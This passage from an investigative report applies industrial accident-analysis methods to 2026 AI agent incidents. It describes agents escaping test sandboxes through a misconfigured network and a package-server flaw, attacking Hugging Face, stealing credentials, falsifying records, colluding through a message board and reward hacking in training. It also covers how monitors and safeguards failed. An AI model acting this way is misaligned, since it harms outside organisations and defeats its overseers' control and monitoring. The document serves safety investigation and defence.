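The five whys, a technique from Toyota's factories, is much quicker. The investigator asks why the incident happened, then asks why about the answer, and carries on for about five rounds. With the facts of the Opus 4.7 case, the chain could go like this:

1. Why did the company's data leak? An agent broke into its website.
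2. Why did the agent attack that website? It took the company for its target.
3. Why did it do that? It could reach the company from inside the exercise.
4. Why could it reach the company? The test machine was connected to the internet.
5. Why was it connected? Somebody had misconfigured the environment.

Every answer is true, and the obvious fix is to correct the configuration. But the chain leaves out the matching name, the missing prohibition, the agent's decision to continue and the lack of a check. The third question had at least two good answers, and choosing one left out the causes behind the other. Someone who answered "because it had the same name" would have traced the event to Irregular's name check and recommended a better search for existing websites.

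Anthropic's July account covered more than this chain. In September, the company called the configuration error the "proximate cause". The error had exposed a second failure in its models.

The August changes show that following the extra branches can lead to more fixes. Anthropic told outside testers to verify that the sandbox is offline before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state what is out of scope and monitor runs live. A five-whys chain that stopped at "misconfigured" would have led directly only to the offline check.

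### Where to stop

Investigators can keep asking why indefinitely, so they need a rule for when to stop. According to Sklet, the US Department of Energy defines root cause analysis as a search for deficiencies in safety management that, if corrected, would prevent the same accident and similar ones. This suggests following each branch of causes until it reaches a fault that someone has the authority to correct, and whose correction would also prevent similar incidents.

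Investigators can reasonably stop tracing causes when they reach one that managers can correct and whose correction would protect every later test, such as "Nobody had to prove that a sandbox was offline before using it." Stopping at "Somebody misconfigured the environment" would be too early, because correcting that repairs only one environment. "People misunderstand one another" is too far back, because no manager can correct it.

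If the evidence on a branch runs out before investigators find a cause, they should mark the branch unknown and say what evidence would settle it. For the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the written agreement and the messages about the set-up would probably be enough.

The stopping point also depends on who is investigating. Irregular can improve its name checks, but only its customers can decide what proof of isolation to demand before sending it a model. The Department of Energy's method includes a diagram that links each cause to the level of management with the responsibility and authority to correct it. This makes it harder for an investigation to stop at the most junior person involved.

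### Lists of possible causes

Predefined lists help investigators notice branches they hadn't thought of. MORT (Management Oversight and Risk Tree) is a large diagram of general questions about specific controls and the management system behind them. SCAT (Systematic Cause Analysis Technique) is a chart whose five blocks lead back from the loss to the incident, its immediate causes, its basic causes and finally a lack of control.

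For AI agents, the system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors that Ezell and colleagues describe can serve as such a list. Under system factors, for example, an investigator would check the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the software around the model. Ezell and colleagues accept that a factor may fit in two groups, and suggest putting it in the one that best helps people find a remedy.

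This list would lead an investigator of the Opus 4.7 run to the vague task, the unnecessary internet access and the agent's mistaken idea of what it was allowed to do. It would be less likely to lead them to Irregular's name check, because choosing a fictional company's name is neither a property of the agent nor an ordinary tool failure.

Legal requirements to find root causes may not specify how to do so. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to carry out "root cause analysis" after serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet described how to do it or what information to use.

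### Choosing between methods

Sklet compared the fourteen methods on seven characteristics:

- whether they show the sequence of events
- whether they examine safety barriers
- how far up they reach, from the workplace to the government
- what model of accidents lies behind them
- whether they reason from the general to the specific or the other way round
- whether they stand alone or supplement another method
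- how much training they require

A sequence chart and a why-tree complement each other. The chart preserves the order of events but can make an incident look like a single chain of events, while the tree shows how conditions combined but largely leaves out time. A cause list is best used as a supplement after investigators have drawn their own tree, since starting with the list could limit what they think of. Barrier analysis examines more closely how each safeguard performed, and AcciMap extends the diagram to companies, regulators and governments.

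Some incidents may be too complicated to draw as a tree of causes. A survey from Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, Sweden's radiation safety authority, sorted investigation methods by how tightly a system's parts depend on one another and how easy the system is to describe. It found no method suited to systems that are loosely connected and hard to describe. Hundreds of agents that work separately but pick up one another's messages arguably fit that description. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could draw a tree for a single break-in but would struggle to draw one for the whole message board.

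### Is there such a thing as a root cause?

Several researchers think the search for a root cause is a mistake. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr, Waring and colleagues (2017) criticised healthcare investigations for seeking "the" root cause and settling for a simple, linear story. In *The problem with '5 whys'*, Card (2017) objected that the technique makes people follow one causal path and assumes that the most distant cause on it is the best place to intervene.

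Card also objects that there is no reason the fifth answer should be a better target than the second. In the Opus 4.7 case, adding an instruction to leave other systems alone would have been easier than changing how two companies communicate, and the reruns suggest it might have worked.

An investigator using the five whys can give several answers to each question, but the result is a why-tree. Giving only one answer to each question is still reasonable for a minor fault with an obvious cause, where a full tree would take longer than the repair.

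The objection to a single root cause is convincing, but it doesn't apply to every investigation that uses the term "root cause". Sklet's *Methods for accident investigation* treats major accidents as usually having multiple, interrelated causal factors. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote widely on accidents, recommended avoiding the word "cause" and asking instead what might have prevented the accident. Anthropic and Irregular could agree that an offline check would have prevented the break-in without agreeing on whose fault it was.

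Investigators also tend to find what they are looking for. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals and argued that the model of accidents behind a manual shapes which causes its users find. The accounts of the Irregular incidents fit this pattern. Irregular, which builds test environments, mostly found problems with environments, while Anthropic, whose September assessment deliberately concentrated on the models, mostly found problems with the models.

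Using several methods reduces this bias, especially if people with different expertise apply them. A written tree also lets outsiders see which branches are missing. Neither fully removes the bias, because a team can share a blind spot and several methods can rest on the same assumptions.

Hindsight is harder to deal with, because a tree contains only the paths that led to the incident, so every condition in it looks like a warning that someone should have noticed. The people running the tests also saw thousands of runs with similar conditions and no harm. Change analysis, another of Sklet's methods, partly corrects for this by comparing the incident with what happened when nothing went wrong. An investigator could look for what differed in runs of the same scenario where Opus 4.7 had the same open connection but stayed on its assigned target. Irregular says that models stayed inside the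 simulation in the vast majority of runs, so there should be many such runs to compare.

### Automating the analysis

Language models can already do some of this work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Simon Mylius (2024) used them to infer possible causes from AI incident reports and arrange those causes in fault trees. A model can suggest many branches in minutes, including some that a tired investigator might miss.

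But a tree built from a public report can't be more accurate or complete than the report. A model reading Anthropic's account in July 2026 could not have known that Opus 4.7 had deleted records or that there was a fourth incident. The model might also fill a gap with a plausible-sounding cause, which would be hard to spot in a neat diagram. Investigators should therefore mark every branch a model suggests as "unknown" until someone finds evidence for it.

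Anthropic automated part of a later stage, the counterfactual test. In longer reruns, a Claude model simulated the outside world's responses, and another model judged whether the agent had repeated the harmful action. People chose the changes and read some of the results, but the company could not check every judgement by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions in much the same way. The fall from 69% to 23% in the Opus 4.7 reruns is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

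## Which safeguards failed, and were they independent?

Barrier analysis starts from the safeguards, whereas a why-tree starts from the harm and traces what contributed to it. For each safeguard that stood, or should have stood, between the hazard and its possible victims, investigators ask whether it existed, was in use and worked. This helps them identify safeguards that worked and safeguards that nobody installed, which are easy to leave off a why-tree. The attack on Hugging Face is a good case for this method because the agents had to get past several safeguards and others were missing.

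### Ways to picture barriers

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes open on the day of the accident, when somebody skips a step or misreads a screen. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, are weaknesses that designers and managers created long before, such as an alarm that nobody tests. The model explains how a company can run for years without an accident even though several of its safeguards are defective. Investigators who use it still have to work out which safeguards to look for.

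A bow-tie diagram is more specific. The central event, the moment when people lose control of the hazard, is in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and the possible consequences are on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the central event, and barriers on the right are meant to limit the damage. In the clinic example, the central event is a message leaving the sandbox, with the block on outgoing mail to its left and the monitor that halts the run to its right.

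Tripod Beta, a method that grew out of research for the oil company Shell, examines each failed or missing barrier in more depth. Investigators describe every step of the incident as a hazard acting on a target, and mark the barriers that should have kept the two apart. For each failed barrier, they then look for the immediate cause, the conditions that made it likely, and the underlying fault in the organisation.

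OpenAI's monitors for reading agents' chains of thought are an example. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in this incident. That gap is the immediate cause. The condition behind it was that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on coding rather than research. The underlying fault was probably that no rule required monitoring wherever an agent had tools, since OpenAI announced such a rule only afterwards.

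All these methods can mislead if the list includes safeguards that could never have stopped the incident. Three tests from Purdue's process safety centre help identify them. A safeguard is effective if it can stop the incident when it works as intended. It is independent if it still works after other safeguards have failed, and if whatever started the incident doesn't also disable it. It is auditable if somebody can check that it works before they need it.

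### The OpenAI case as a bow-tie

In the table below, the central event is the agents' first connection to the internet after OpenAI rebuilt its package server. The rows run from the threat at the top to the consequences at the bottom. "Alignment training" means the training that shapes how a model behaves.

| Place in the bow-tie | Barrier | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | | | Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to score |
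| Prevention | Solvable tasks | Absent for part of the test | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Prevention | Instructions | Bypassed | Agents knew that other methods were forbidden and tried to hide their use |
| Prevention | Alignment training | Mostly failed | A few agents refused to join the attack, but most took part |
| Prevention | Safety classifiers | Switched off | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability |
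| Prevention | Production prompts and automatic review of risky actions | Absent | OpenAI used them in its products but not in this test |
| Prevention | Security monitoring in June | Worked | An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run |
| Prevention | On-call staff | Did not act | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| Prevention | Network isolation | Worked, then bypassed | It blocked direct connections but not requests sent through the package server |
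| Prevention | Package server | Bypassed | Agents used an unknown flaw to send requests out through it |
| **Central event** | | | **Agents reached the internet on 8 July** |
| Mitigation | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Absent | It did not cover these evaluations |
| Mitigation | Security monitoring in July | Worked late | The alert came eleven and a half days after the central event |
| Mitigation | Hugging Face's defences | Partly bypassed, then worked | Agents broke in, but Hugging Face detected them and cut them off |
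| **Consequences** | | | Agents stole private data and credentials from Hugging Face and took over some of OpenAI's research systems |

Some of these barriers are hard to label with one word. Alignment training didn't prevent the break-in, but it did restrain certain actions. METR found an agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that kept attacking but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. An investigator who recorded only "failed" would lose this information.

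The instructions may even have prolonged the attack by warning agents that a solution by any other method would count as a failure. Many agents already had the correct flag but kept going because they thought a scorer would check how they had obtained it. There was no such check, but the warning gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence.

Hugging Face had several defences. Its scanner rejected uploads that contained stolen credentials, and its filters blocked traffic that looked automated. Agents looked for ways around both, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and its response ended the attack.

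By then most of the attacking agents had already stopped. METR thinks some outside process probably killed the large group that stopped early on 12 July. This doesn't belong in the table because nobody is known to have intended it as a safeguard. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced many more attackers for another day and a half.

OpenAI also couldn't have kept every production safeguard in place. According to OpenAI, its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym itself, so leaving them on would probably have spoiled the test. A prompt telling agents to stay within bounds doesn't conflict with the test, because an agent can follow it and still attack its assigned target. Neither does a second model that reviews risky actions, provided it knows which target the agent may attack.

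AISI's bow-tie would show far fewer preventive barriers on the left, because AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the classifiers itself. A volunteer stopped the worst case by refusing to approve malicious code, but AISI had no way to audit that person's vigilance. The sandbox kept agents away from AISI's other internal systems, but AISI reports that no agent tried to break out, so there is less evidence that the sandbox works than if it had held under attack.

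### Barriers that failed together

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that disables several barriers at once. At Texas City, the level reading on the tower was wrong and the high-level alarm on the blowdown drum had a damaged float. The same refinery maintained both instruments, and the CSB found weaknesses in its maintenance, so the two protections were less separate than they look on a diagram.

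The barriers in the OpenAI case were linked in similar ways. The decision to test the models without production safeguards removed the classifiers, the prompts and the automatic review all at once. Agents gained both internet access and a way to contact one another by misusing the package server. Many research jobs also shared a login for that server until early July.

The server's flaws probably weakened alignment training too, by helping to make the research model more inclined to look for security gaps. OpenAI trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the server to exchange messages and reach the internet. It later found that agents in training had sometimes received rewards after probing their surroundings in forbidden ways.

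Monitoring was not fully independent either. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The alert had already gone off by then, and OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool. An attack that began by stealing those credentials might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The table lists eleven barriers, counting June's and July's monitoring as one, but they were not eleven independent chances to stop the attack. Investigators should draw a line between any two barriers that share a server, a login, a decision or a training run, and ask what would happen if the shared element failed.

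### Putting numbers on the layers

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to assess whether a plant has enough barriers. They estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each independent barrier will fail when needed.

Suppose agents make 10 attempts to escape, and each attempt has to get through two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100. If the barriers are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, so the lab should expect one escape if it repeats the whole exercise a thousand times.

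Suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is 10% of 1 in 100, or 0.001 per attempt. The chance that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. Adding the two and multiplying by 10 attempts gives about 0.011 expected escapes, eleven times as many as if the barriers failed independently.

| Assumption | Chance that both barriers fail | Expected escapes in 10 attempts |
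|---|---|---|
| The barriers are independent | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10% of failures share a cause | 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011 | 0.011 |
| Separate failures become ten times rarer, but the shared cause remains | 0.001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0010 | 0.010 |

The last row shows why strengthening each barrier on its own may not be worth the effort. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A third barrier that depended on the same thing would help just as little.

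A plant can estimate failure rates from years of valve and alarm tests, but AI labs have little comparable data. OpenAI's timeline lists three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package server on 6 July, all unsuccessful. Agents got out 35 hours later. Three blocked attempts are statistically compatible with a barrier that fails as often as 63% of the time. A lab would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to support a claim that the barrier fails no more than 1 time in 100, and that claim would cover only the kinds of attempts it had tried.

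### When one agent tells the others

The calculation also assumes that one agent's success doesn't help the next. Suppose a lab launches 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way through both barriers. If the agents can't communicate, the lab should expect one escape.

If the agents can communicate, there is still a 63% chance that at least one finds a way through, but that agent can now publish the route. If 700 agents follow it, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face, the expected number of escapes rises from 1 to about 440. For any agent that has read the message, the barriers' failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to close to 100% until somebody closes the gap.

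According to METR's chart, about 20% of agents on the message board were taking part in the attack on 11 July before one of them confirmed that it could make Hugging Face's server disclose files. Participation then rose above 90%.

An episode two days earlier suggests that publishing a discovery matters as much as making it. Few agents copied those that seem to have been the first to falsify their command records. METR suggests this may be because the first agents had not packaged their methods for others to use. Then another agent posted a ready-made version with instructions, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their records.

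Keeping agents apart is therefore a separate barrier and belongs in the bow-tie diagram. A lab could give each run its own copy of the package server, erase the copy afterwards and make sure that the runs share no storage. One agent might still escape, but it would be much harder for it to tell the other 9,999 agents how.

### Would today's monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because by 04:38 on 10 July, a day before Hugging Face's server first disclosed confidential data, agents had already reached the internet, built a message board and broken into the application on Modal. Detecting any one of these in time would have been enough.

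The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also concludes that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack. The agents' openness supports this too. Many of them wrote that they were cheating or acting outside their task, which should be easier for a monitor to catch than the excuses Mythos 5 wrote.

OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so testing the improved monitor on the same incident can overstate how well it would detect new ones. OpenAI doesn't report how the version from early July would have performed.

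It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In a batch of 20,000 runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% would produce 200 false alarms, which would take 100 hours to check at half an hour each. False alarms are a particular problem in cyber tests, where agents are supposed to attack something.

An alarm also has to lead somebody to stop the run. According to OpenAI's own record, its staff received a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. They traced it to agents that were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network, but let the run continue. The claim about monitoring may well be right, but it doesn't show that the attack would have ended sooner.

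OpenAI could test the claim more fairly by running the pre-incident monitor on every ExploitGym transcript from that week, in chronological order, including those of well-behaved agents. OpenAI would set the alarm threshold beforehand and report when the first correct alarm came and how many false alarms came before it. It could then test the current monitor on incidents that weren't used to develop it, such as AISI's. Unannounced drills would show whether on-call staff now stop a run when the alarm is real.

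### Does the production set-up cut the behaviour 100-fold?

OpenAI also claims that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with the prompt and surrounding software from its products. It bases this on an evaluation it built after the incident, which compared that setup with the shorter, more general prompts it uses to test research models.

A large effect is believable because an operator's note forbidding access was enough to stop Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns, although that was a different model.

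The 100-fold figure is harder to assess. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't publish the number of runs or the rates behind the ratio. Suppose 10% of agents misbehaved with the basic prompt and none did in 500 runs with the production set-up. The true rate with the production set-up could still be as high as 0.6%, which would be only a 17-fold reduction. The lab would need about 3,000 runs with no cases to support a 100-fold reduction.

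It is also unclear which set-up and model produced the result. OpenAI's post attributes it to the ChatGPT set-up, but its technical report mentions ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding product, in another. The passages may describe two experiments, or one may contain a mistake. OpenAI shut down the main attacking model on 25 July, so it probably tested a different model unless it finished the evaluation within a few days of the discovery.

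Even a true 100-fold reduction might not have been enough, since applied evenly to 700 attackers, it would leave seven. According to METR, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and later discovered how to make the server disclose files. But seven agents could have helped one another far less, so the attack might have stalled. To find out, OpenAI would have to test groups of agents with a working message board, including peers that urge them to break the rules. It would also have to change the prompt and the software separately to learn which one matters.

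Outside evidence cannot yet settle either claim. OpenAI and METR had agreed that METR would not investigate how well the safeguards worked, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

OpenAI presents prompts and automatic review partly as ways of reducing misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The LessWrong post objects that this confuses limiting the effects of misalignment with reducing misalignment itself. The difference matters for a barrier analysis because, if a prompt restrains a model that would otherwise attack, the danger returns whenever someone runs the model without the prompt, as OpenAI did in July.

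### Can barrier models cope with a hazard that adapts?

Barrier models come from industries where the hazard, such as pressure in a tank, doesn't learn. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in the barriers line up by chance, but an agent can look for them. The holes don't need to line up at the same moment, because an agent can get through one barrier, keep what it gained and wait for a chance at the next. On 19 July, agents regained control of OpenAI's package server with a key that others had stolen six days before.

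Safeguards are more likely to fail when agents can retry quickly. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log failed, according to Fortune (2026), but agents could replace a failed approach very quickly. A barrier that stops 99% of independent attempts has about a 50% chance of stopping all of 69 attempts, and about a 1% chance of stopping all of 459. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns from its failures may need fewer attempts.

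Security engineers use layered defenses even though attackers adapt. They assume that any single barrier will fail, then ask what the attacker would gain and how soon anyone would notice. OpenAI takes this view in its report and calls for independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and for regular attempts to break those controls using its own models. Short-lived credentials and machines that start fresh for each run also help, because an attacker that loses what it gained has to defeat the earlier barriers again.

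With this approach, we ask how long the barrier holds and whether we can respond before it fails, instead of how often it fails. OpenAI's agents needed about 76 hours to get from the internet to Hugging Face's confidential data. Responders who noticed within a day would have had ample time to act, but OpenAI's alert took more than eleven days.

The margin will probably shrink. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A lab that relies on delay therefore has to remeasure that delay for each new model, by letting the model attack a copy of the test environment and timing how long each barrier holds.

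## Why did the agents act as they did?

A misconfigured sandbox explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why it attacked one. Every agent in AISI's exercise had open internet access, yet they took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. At Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, while Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised one. Internet access was a causal factor in all these cases, but a lab that only removes it may see the same conduct in its next test.

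### The T2 Laboratories explosion

Chemical investigators also separate the event that sets off an accident from the hazard behind it. In 2007, operators at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, were making a petrol additive when they reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor exploded, killing an owner and three operators. The explosion was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT, according to AIChE. The cooling probably failed, but that didn't explain why a loss of cooling could destroy the plant.

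The CSB tested T2's recipe in a laboratory and found that it could produce two reactions that gave off heat. T2 wanted only the first. The second started above 390°F, slightly hotter than normal production, and could run out of control. Claims Journal (2009) reports that this was T2's 175th batch and that the company had not recognised the hazard despite several near misses.

The tests didn't establish why the cooling failed. PCI Magazine's *CSB Releases Final Report on T2 Laboratories Explosion* gives two possible causes, a blocked water pipe or a faulty valve. The CSB could leave the question open because the recipe was dangerous either way. AI investigators can likewise rerun an agent to learn what it tends to do under certain conditions, even if they never find out exactly what triggered its behavior in the incident.

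### Three groups of causes

The framework from Ezell and colleagues helps investigators decide which conditions to test. It describes a causal chain in which system factors (how the developer built the agent) and contextual factors (the situation the agent was in) lead to cognitive errors, which then lead to harm. An investigator who finds that an agent misjudged its target should therefore also look for what caused the misjudgement.

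In the clinic example, the agent's error might be to assume that the forty patients were fictional. A contextual factor would be a prompt that didn't say whether the addresses were real. A system factor would be earlier training in which every patient was fictional and sending messages freely did no harm. Contextual factors can differ between tasks, but a system factor is present wherever the model is used and can cause a whole class of incidents.

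### Impossible tasks

The difficulty of the tasks is the clearest contextual factor in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks and 7% were among the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

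OpenAI considers these tasks a significant reason why agents probed their sandboxes. That is plausible, but the ratio doesn't prove it. An agent that is stuck on its task runs longer than one that solves it, so it has more time to find the board. Agents also used the board to ask for help, which an agent with a solution rarely needs. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. At least in this group, task difficulty may explain who found the board more than who attacked.

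Having an unsolved task was also not enough by itself to make an agent use the main board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. More than 3,000 agents with unsolved tasks would therefore have stayed away from it or never found it.

The 198 tasks that agents never solved may not be the same as the impossible ones, either. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360, can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Both figures could be right if agents sometimes retrieved the flag by a forbidden route, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method. Some of the 700 solved tasks would then have been impossible to solve using the specified flaw, and the ratio of 47 would not compare possible tasks with impossible ones.

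The UK case shows that agents can misbehave even without an impossible task. AISI's faulty prompt, which made the task look unsolvable, affected only some of the runs that went wrong. To learn how much the fault contributed, investigators need to know how common it was among the runs that went well. For example, if 40 of the 122 runs had the faulty prompt, including seven of the ten bad runs, the rate of misconduct would be 17.5% with the fault and 3.7% without it. The fault would then matter a great deal, but it would not explain the other three bad runs.

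### Longer runs

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. Some had far higher reasoning limits than its products offer. OpenAI set these limits itself, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than the one between solved and unsolved tasks.

There are two possible explanations for why agents with more time were more likely to join the board. They may have had more chances to find it, or they may have become more willing to break rules as their permitted options ran out. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to forbidden methods as their runs went on. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by showing the board to some agents early in a run and to others late, then comparing how many join.

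Anthropic has some evidence for the second explanation. It restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three more steps of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. If this holds for other models, a rule at the top of the prompt may have little effect ten hours later, and labs should repeat it during the run.

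### What training rewarded

To look for system factors, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the set-up to get the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and also received a reward.

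Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so tasks like these could teach a model to look for another way in whenever its normal tools fail. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs for the main attacking model. Agents also learned to leave one another messages in shared systems. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to another agent, became much more common. OpenAI thinks agents learned this from legitimate training in which they cooperate through an approved tool.

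The trend fits OpenAI's explanation, but a model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it might find more weaknesses without becoming more inclined to look for them. The research model's 95% share of the attackers also does not show that it was more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the share depends partly on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. METR could not check the training explanation, which was outside the scope of its investigation.

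Anthropic searched its own training data and found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or application was simulated. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway, which was true. Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulated settings may bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. But this behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

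### Were the agents stealing answers or studying the scorer?

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass their tests by cheating, but disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they went there to steal solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the transcripts of earlier attempts, so at least 86 showed both interests. When these classifiers had to pick one main motive, they picked the scorer for about 60% of the attackers and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

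The agents' circumstances favour METR's account. They could already generate the correct flag for any task, so a stolen flag would have been little use. They still lacked a way past the check they expected on their methods. However, the search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent was looking for a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym. Such transcripts could contain solutions, clues about scoring or both.

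What the agents were trying to do affects the corrective action. If they were looking for solutions, labs should guard the solutions better. If they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, labs should also reconsider what they tell agents about scoring. Without the warning about other methods, many agents might have submitted the flag without leaving the test, though they would still have cheated.

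A desire for a good score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked or gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. One had a large budget left but agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its own chances, so the choice was less selfless than it sounds. But METR also found that many agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks.

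Agents also used their peers' behaviour as an excuse. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that agents considered alerting a human in only three to six of about 1,300 transcripts, and none of them did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A lab could easily give agents a way to report a problem and see whether they use it.

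### Did Anthropic's models know their targets were real?

In July, Anthropic's main explanation for its models' conduct was that they thought they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it found that each model had made a different mistake or mixture of mistakes.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What Anthropic's tests suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Stronger evidence that they were real changed its words more than its actions |
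| Research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | It misread the evidence, but its belief did affect its actions |
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Its actions depended on whether it thought it had permission |
| Early Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It never questioned its permission, but Anthropic has not rerun this case |

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%, so a sincere belief that the internet was simulated can't have been the main reason it continued at that point.

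When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

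The research model's mistake looks more genuine. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and when Anthropic replayed that stretch, it reached the wrong answer 75% of the time. When Anthropic showed it only clear evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, still trying to finish a task it could no longer complete.

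Telling the agents that their targets were real would therefore probably have helped with the research model but done little for Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real. Clear limits on which systems an agent may access, and a permitted way to give up, would address more of these cases.

### Changing one condition at a time

The CSB still uses experiments like those in the T2 case. After a more recent explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour, it commissioned tests of the reactor's full recipe and of one ingredient, a sugar syrup, on its own (CSB, *Appendix C Reactivity Testing Results*). Comparing the two can help show whether the syrup is dangerous alone or only in the mixture. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the tests confirmed that the reactor's contents could cause a runaway reaction and an explosion like the one at the plant.

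Similar experiments could test most of the explanations for the attack on Hugging Face. In each, the lab would randomly assign agents to the original or the changed condition and keep everything else the same, including the time limit.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Repair the task so that a permitted solution exists | Far fewer agents probe the sandbox |
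| Fear of the scorer | Remove the warning that other methods count as failure | Agents submit the flag and stop |
| Influence of other agents | Leave the message board empty | Few agents attack on their own |
| No permitted way out | Add a way to quit or report a fault | Agents use it instead of attacking |

Small effects take many runs to detect. If 80% of agents misbehave and a change cuts this to 40%, about 25 runs with the change and 25 without it will usually reveal the difference. If the change cuts the rate from 10% to 5%, the lab needs about 435 of each. This could get expensive if the runs are long.

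Investigators also have to choose where in the transcript to restart an agent. If they restart it halfway through, its context includes its earlier misconduct, and it may simply continue. If they start from the beginning, they have to simulate the whole outside world. Anthropic did this with a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5.

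Those percentages are a poor guide to what the models would do on the real internet. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of its surroundings as fake, this time correctly. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The difference between the two models is more informative, because both faced the same problem.

### Retraining without the suspect data

Reruns can test contextual factors, but the lab has to change the training to test a system factor. In an ablation, researchers train a model again without one part of the original training and compare it with the original. They can also add something to the training and see whether the behaviour changes.

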